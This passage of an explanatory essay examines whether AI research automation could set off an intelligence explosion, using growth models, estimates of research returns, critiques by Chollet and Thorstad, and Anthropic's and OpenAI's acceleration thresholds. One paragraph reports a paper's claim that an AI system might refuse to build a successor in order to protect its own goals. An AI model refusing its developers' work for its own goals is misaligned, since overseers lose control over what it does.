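A single order does have a weakness, because tests stop being useful once models score near the maximum. Anthropic notes that models went from low single digits on SWE-bench to near the maximum in two years. On CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, they went from about 20% to near the maximum in fifteen months. By then, a system ordered to raise either score could hardly have told whether a successor was better. Somebody has to decide what the next test should measure, so part of goal-setting also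 recurs, though at the recent pace it does so every year or two rather than in every round.

Companies may also keep people in the loop deliberately. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it didn't expect to be able to safely use Claude to develop future frontier models without substantial human oversight or understanding, even if that became technically possible. The Romanian news report *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale* quotes the statement. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads an earlier version of the prospectus as making "closing the loop" the core business plan, with Anthropic losing to rivals if it fails. A company under that pressure could keep people in the loop but give them less and less time for each decision.

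*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) raises a different doubt, that an AI system that cared about its own goals might decline to build a more capable successor. The successor may have other goals and the power to pursue them, which is the same danger that people face from advanced AI. This matters most if the system itself decides whether to build the successor. A system that simply builds what people order would carry on, and one that could reliably pass on its goals would have less reason to refuse.

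### When progress speeds up

Economists have a model that shows what Good's argument is missing. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, measured so that *S* doubles when the same performance takes half the computing power. Let *R* be research effort. Then

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *R*^*l* × *S*^(−*b*).

The exponent *l* measures how much extra research effort helps. It is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves, and *c* is a constant. The economist Charles Jones introduced this kind of model in 1995 for technology in general.

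While people do the research, *R* depends on hiring. If hiring stops, *R* stays constant and growth slows down as *S* rises. Once AI does the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. *R* is then proportional to *S*, which gives

growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*^(*l* − *b*).

If *l* is greater than *b*, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If *l* is smaller, AI systems keep improving themselves, but more and more slowly.

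Each doubling of *S* multiplies the time needed for the next doubling by 2^(*b* − *l*). When *b* = 1, this factor is 0.87 for *l* = 1.2, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and 1.23 for *l* = 0.7, so each takes 23% more. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *l* (with *b* = 1) | Tenth doubling takes | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) take |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
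| 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 3.2 years | 15 years |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than four years. In the last row, the loop slows down, but software still becomes a thousand times as efficient in fifteen years. How sharply progress accelerates also depends on the gap between *l* and *b*. With *l* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, the ratio is the same as in the first row, but each doubling takes only about 7% less time than the one before.

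The model accounts for the number of AI researchers but not their intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore describes it as a labour explosion, and as something of a lower bound, since a laboratory could also use its researchers to make the next ones smarter. The model can also overestimate effective research effort, which rises more slowly than *S* if experiments need chips that the laboratory doesn't have.

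### Estimates of *l*/*b*

The ratio *l*/*b* can be worked out from past growth rates. When software improves at a steady rate, the push from growing research effort exactly offsets the drag from harder ideas. That means *l* times the growth of *R* equals *b* times the growth of *S*, so

*l*/*b* = (growth rate of *S*)/(growth rate of *R*).

Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates for both. For software efficiency at the frontier they range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only pre-training and others the whole process. The number of staff at leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Research effort is some mixture of the two. Converting these multiples to continuous growth rates, by taking logarithms, gives the following ratios:

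| Yearly gain in software efficiency | *l*/*b* if research effort doubles each year | *l*/*b* if it grows 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 1.9 |

Most of these values are above 1, but those near 1 are inconclusive. Forethought reached a similarly wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6 with 1.2 in the middle, in its work on how quick and big a software intelligence explosion would be.

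The table may also overstate the case for acceleration. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past gains depended on growing compute, and they estimate gains of 1.5-fold a year for small models. Using that figure lowers the ratio to between 0.3 and 0.6. The rate for a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips is probably somewhere between the small-model and frontier estimates, but nobody knows where in that range.

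Another reason for caution is that all these figures come from years in which people did nearly all the research. An extra thousand copies of one model might duplicate each other's work more than a thousand people do, which would lower *l*. But they might also coordinate better, since they can share notes instantly.

### How short a round can get

The formula treats improvement as continuous, but it happens in steps, one new model at a time. Somebody has to find the improvement, train the model and put it to work before the next round can benefit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of a round the generation time, and argues that it matters more than most models of intelligence explosions imply.

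The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the extreme case in 1985. Suppose AI systems take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. This result requires the length of each round to shrink towards zero. If every round takes at least a month, at most 48 fit into four years, and the total improvement is finite as long as each round's improvement is.

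The first row of the earlier table reaches this limit quickly. Its twentieth doubling would take only 13 days, which is a short time to design, train and check a frontier model. A scaffold could be improved much faster, although the improvements may run out sooner.

Progress can still be fast with a minimum generation time. Software that became twice as good in one round, four times as good in the next and sixteen times in the one after would be improving faster than any exponential, even if each round took six months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes this explosive but never infinite growth as the default when a loop has discrete rounds and improves strongly enough.

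*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that only part of a possible gain may get through the pipeline. For example, a model might suggest ten good ideas a week to a laboratory that has the staff to evaluate only two. The model's research ability would then have risen much more than the laboratory's.

### Chollet's objections

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, disputed Good's argument in his 2017 essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence isn't only in the brain, because a person's abilities also depend on a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture that has accumulated knowledge for thousands of years. In his view, a superhuman brain on its own would not achieve superhuman things. He also pointed out that no individual human has designed an intelligence greater than their own, and argued that if anyone does, it will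 be a civilisation.

Chollet's argument is a good reply to the idea of a single machine rewriting itself in isolation. It is weaker against an AI company, which already has the tools, the accumulated knowledge and thousands of agents that share results. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* treats the whole research system as the thing that improves, including the processes that evaluate and train new models. Chollet's argument then becomes a warning about bottlenecks, because a system improves only as fast as the parts that everything else depends on.

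He also argued from the history of science, which already improves itself because its discoveries produce better instruments and methods. The number of scientists and the money they spend have grown exponentially, yet progress, in his judgement, has been roughly linear. He expected the same pattern in AI.

An important difference between automated AI research and science is that better AI software makes more AI researchers affordable, while a discovery in physics doesn't produce more physicists. Chollet's description of progress as "roughly linear" also depends on the measure. Measured by compute saved, AI software has improved about threefold every year, which is exponential. His argument is stronger if progress is measured by something like important new ideas per decade, because nobody has shown a comparable rise in those.

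### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more detailed case in "Against the singularity hypothesis" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024). One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. He cites Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

The growth model already includes this effect as the exponent *b*, so we can use it to check how much the chip example counts against acceleration. Density doubled roughly every two years, or about 21 times over the period, while research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. The ratio *l*/*b* was therefore about 5, far above what acceleration requires. If denser chips could have done the work of chip researchers, with no other limits, progress would have sped up even though ideas were getting harder to find.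 But real chip progress also needed factories, which became very expensive.

Thorstad also points to cases where exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in ability. Chess programs, for example, gain a roughly constant number of Elo points, the usual measure of playing strength, for each doubling of computing power.

But Elo is a logarithmic scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that a steady rise in Elo points is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so the same improvement in chess programs can look linear or exponential. This weakens Thorstad's example but doesn't give Good's side a better one, because nobody knows which scale research ability follows. Odds are the natural measure if solving a hard research problem is like beating a strong player, but if each further problem takes ten times the odds, the number of problems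 solved grows only linearly even as the odds rise exponentially.

His most persuasive point is that the burden of proof falls on those who predict an explosion. An explosion needs fast growth to continue through many orders of magnitude, and fast growth in most fields has ended much sooner, so Good was not justified in saying that one would "unquestionably" happen. The point has less force against a smaller claim, such as that AI software could become a hundred times as efficient within two years before the acceleration ended. Growth that stalled after that gain, which is about seven doublings, would fall short of a singularity, but governments would still find it hard to keep up with.

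### Progress without research taste

Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if its models never developed research taste. If choosing a direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work and Claude does the rest, each researcher can direct far more work than before.

Suppose choosing takes 5% of the hours in a project and AI does the rest of the work. A researcher who used to do everything can then spend all her time choosing and direct 20 times as many projects, if there are enough chips for them. This is a large gain, but it happens only once. After that, research effort grows only if the company hires more people or each choice takes less human time.

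In the growth model with *l* = *b* = 1, a 20-fold increase in research effort makes software improve 20 times as fast at first. As ideas get harder to find, progress slows, returning to its old rate once the software is 20 times as good. Progress has not compounded in the sense that matters for Good's argument, because the better software no longer leads to more research.

Anthropic's conclusion therefore requires the human share of the work to keep shrinking. The company thinks the most likely future is one where people still set directions and judge results, and a firm of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. People would then supply at most 1% of the hours the work would take without AI in the first case, and 0.1% in the second. At 0.1%, a project that once took a researcher a year, or 2,000 hours, would get two hours of human thought. That may be enough to pick a promising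 question, but it seems very little time to check the answer, so the agents would need good judgment about results even if people still chose the problems.

### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term "recursive self-improvement", which people use for both weak and strong loops. They ask instead whether acceleration would sustain itself, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers, the supply of chips and other outside inputs stayed the same.

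Their condition is a product of three effects. Better models raise research effort, more research effort improves the algorithms, and better algorithms make the next models more capable. If each effect is measured as the percentage change that follows from a 1% change in the previous step, the product has to exceed 1 for the condition to hold. With a product of 0.6, a 1% improvement in models leads to a 0.6% improvement in the next ones, and the gains keep shrinking with each cycle.

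They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, they estimate that the gain since the arrival of coding agents has been about 9% a point. At that rate, a model ten points better would make researchers 2.4 times as productive, compared with 4 times at 15% a point.

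On these figures, the loop is real but too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues say the calculation is rough. The 15% depends on the return to research, the same *l*/*b* whose estimates vary widely. If the true return were about 60% higher than the value they used, the threshold would drop to 9%, and the loop would already be at the tipping point. The 9% is also uncertain because it relies on people's estimates of their own productivity, which tend to be too high. Naam found that agents manage much shorter tasks in companies' real work than on benchmarks, which is another reason to doubt that a point on the index adds as much research as it seems to.

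The gain per point has also been rising, so a loop that falls short of the threshold this year could pass it later even if the returns to research stay the same.

A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. For example, agents might make kernels much faster, and progress would look rapid until the parts of training they couldn't improve accounted for most of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect such spurts because AI is likely to be better at some parts of model training than others, particularly those where results are easy to check.

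Money provides a second, slower loop, because more capable models earn more, which pays for chips and data to train better ones. The two loops together could therefore cause acceleration even if neither could alone. METR (2026), a summary that two of the paper's authors wrote, gives several reasons why an acceleration might fade but doesn't find overwhelming evidence for any of them. It says that an extended and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

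### Signs of acceleration

Capabilities have been improving faster. Anthropic says the length of task AI systems can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Compute and staff were also growing quickly, so this 75% increase in pace doesn't show how much AI contributed to it.

METR sought better evidence using Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier (AP, 2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, largely agreed. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but it was hard to say by how much. He said METR also found that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its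 own, and that by default the pace could rise further.

McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but without those details outsiders can't check how much of the doubling AI caused.

A doubling fits what researchers say about their own work. In Anthropic's poll, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it. If labour and compute replace each other as poorly as they seem to in American factories (*r* = −0.4 in the formula for combining them), having four times the labour with the same chips multiplies the pace by about 1.8. The match may be a coincidence, since Anthropic's supply of chips also grew and the poll probably overstates the gain.

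### Company thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI have written down in advance what rate of progress would worry them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) summarises this threshold as met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

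Anthropic's public position on whether it had met the threshold changed within about a week. In an amended prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, filed on 2 November 2026, the company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, said that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, a second amendment to the prospectus said that the company had decided that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner points out that the system card and the second amendment are compatible, because the card concerns a single model and the amendment concerns the company's expected progress.

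The determination is therefore a forecast, and weaker evidence than a measured doubling would be. It would be unusual for a company to tell investors this without believing it, although a claim of rapid progress could attract investors as well as alarm them. The argument for deciding early is that by the time a doubling had been measured, it would be too late to prepare for it. In the first amendment, Anthropic admits that it has failed to recognise significant accelerations before they happened and may fail again.

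OpenAI (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber abilities under its Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version of the framework also sets thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. One sign would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

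In the OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. That is close to asking whether the model had reached the "High" level, and by their answers it probably had. Reaching that level is still far from a fivefold speed-up, because an engineer's help makes a researcher's work faster but doesn't remove the need for experiments.

A company could pass all these thresholds without a self-sustaining loop. If AI doubled the speed of research and the pace then stayed there, that would meet Anthropic's definition even though Good's argument had failed. Researchers could distinguish a self-sustaining loop from a one-time speedup only by observing whether progress kept accelerating in a laboratory whose staff and chip supply had stopped growing, and no leading laboratory is in that position.
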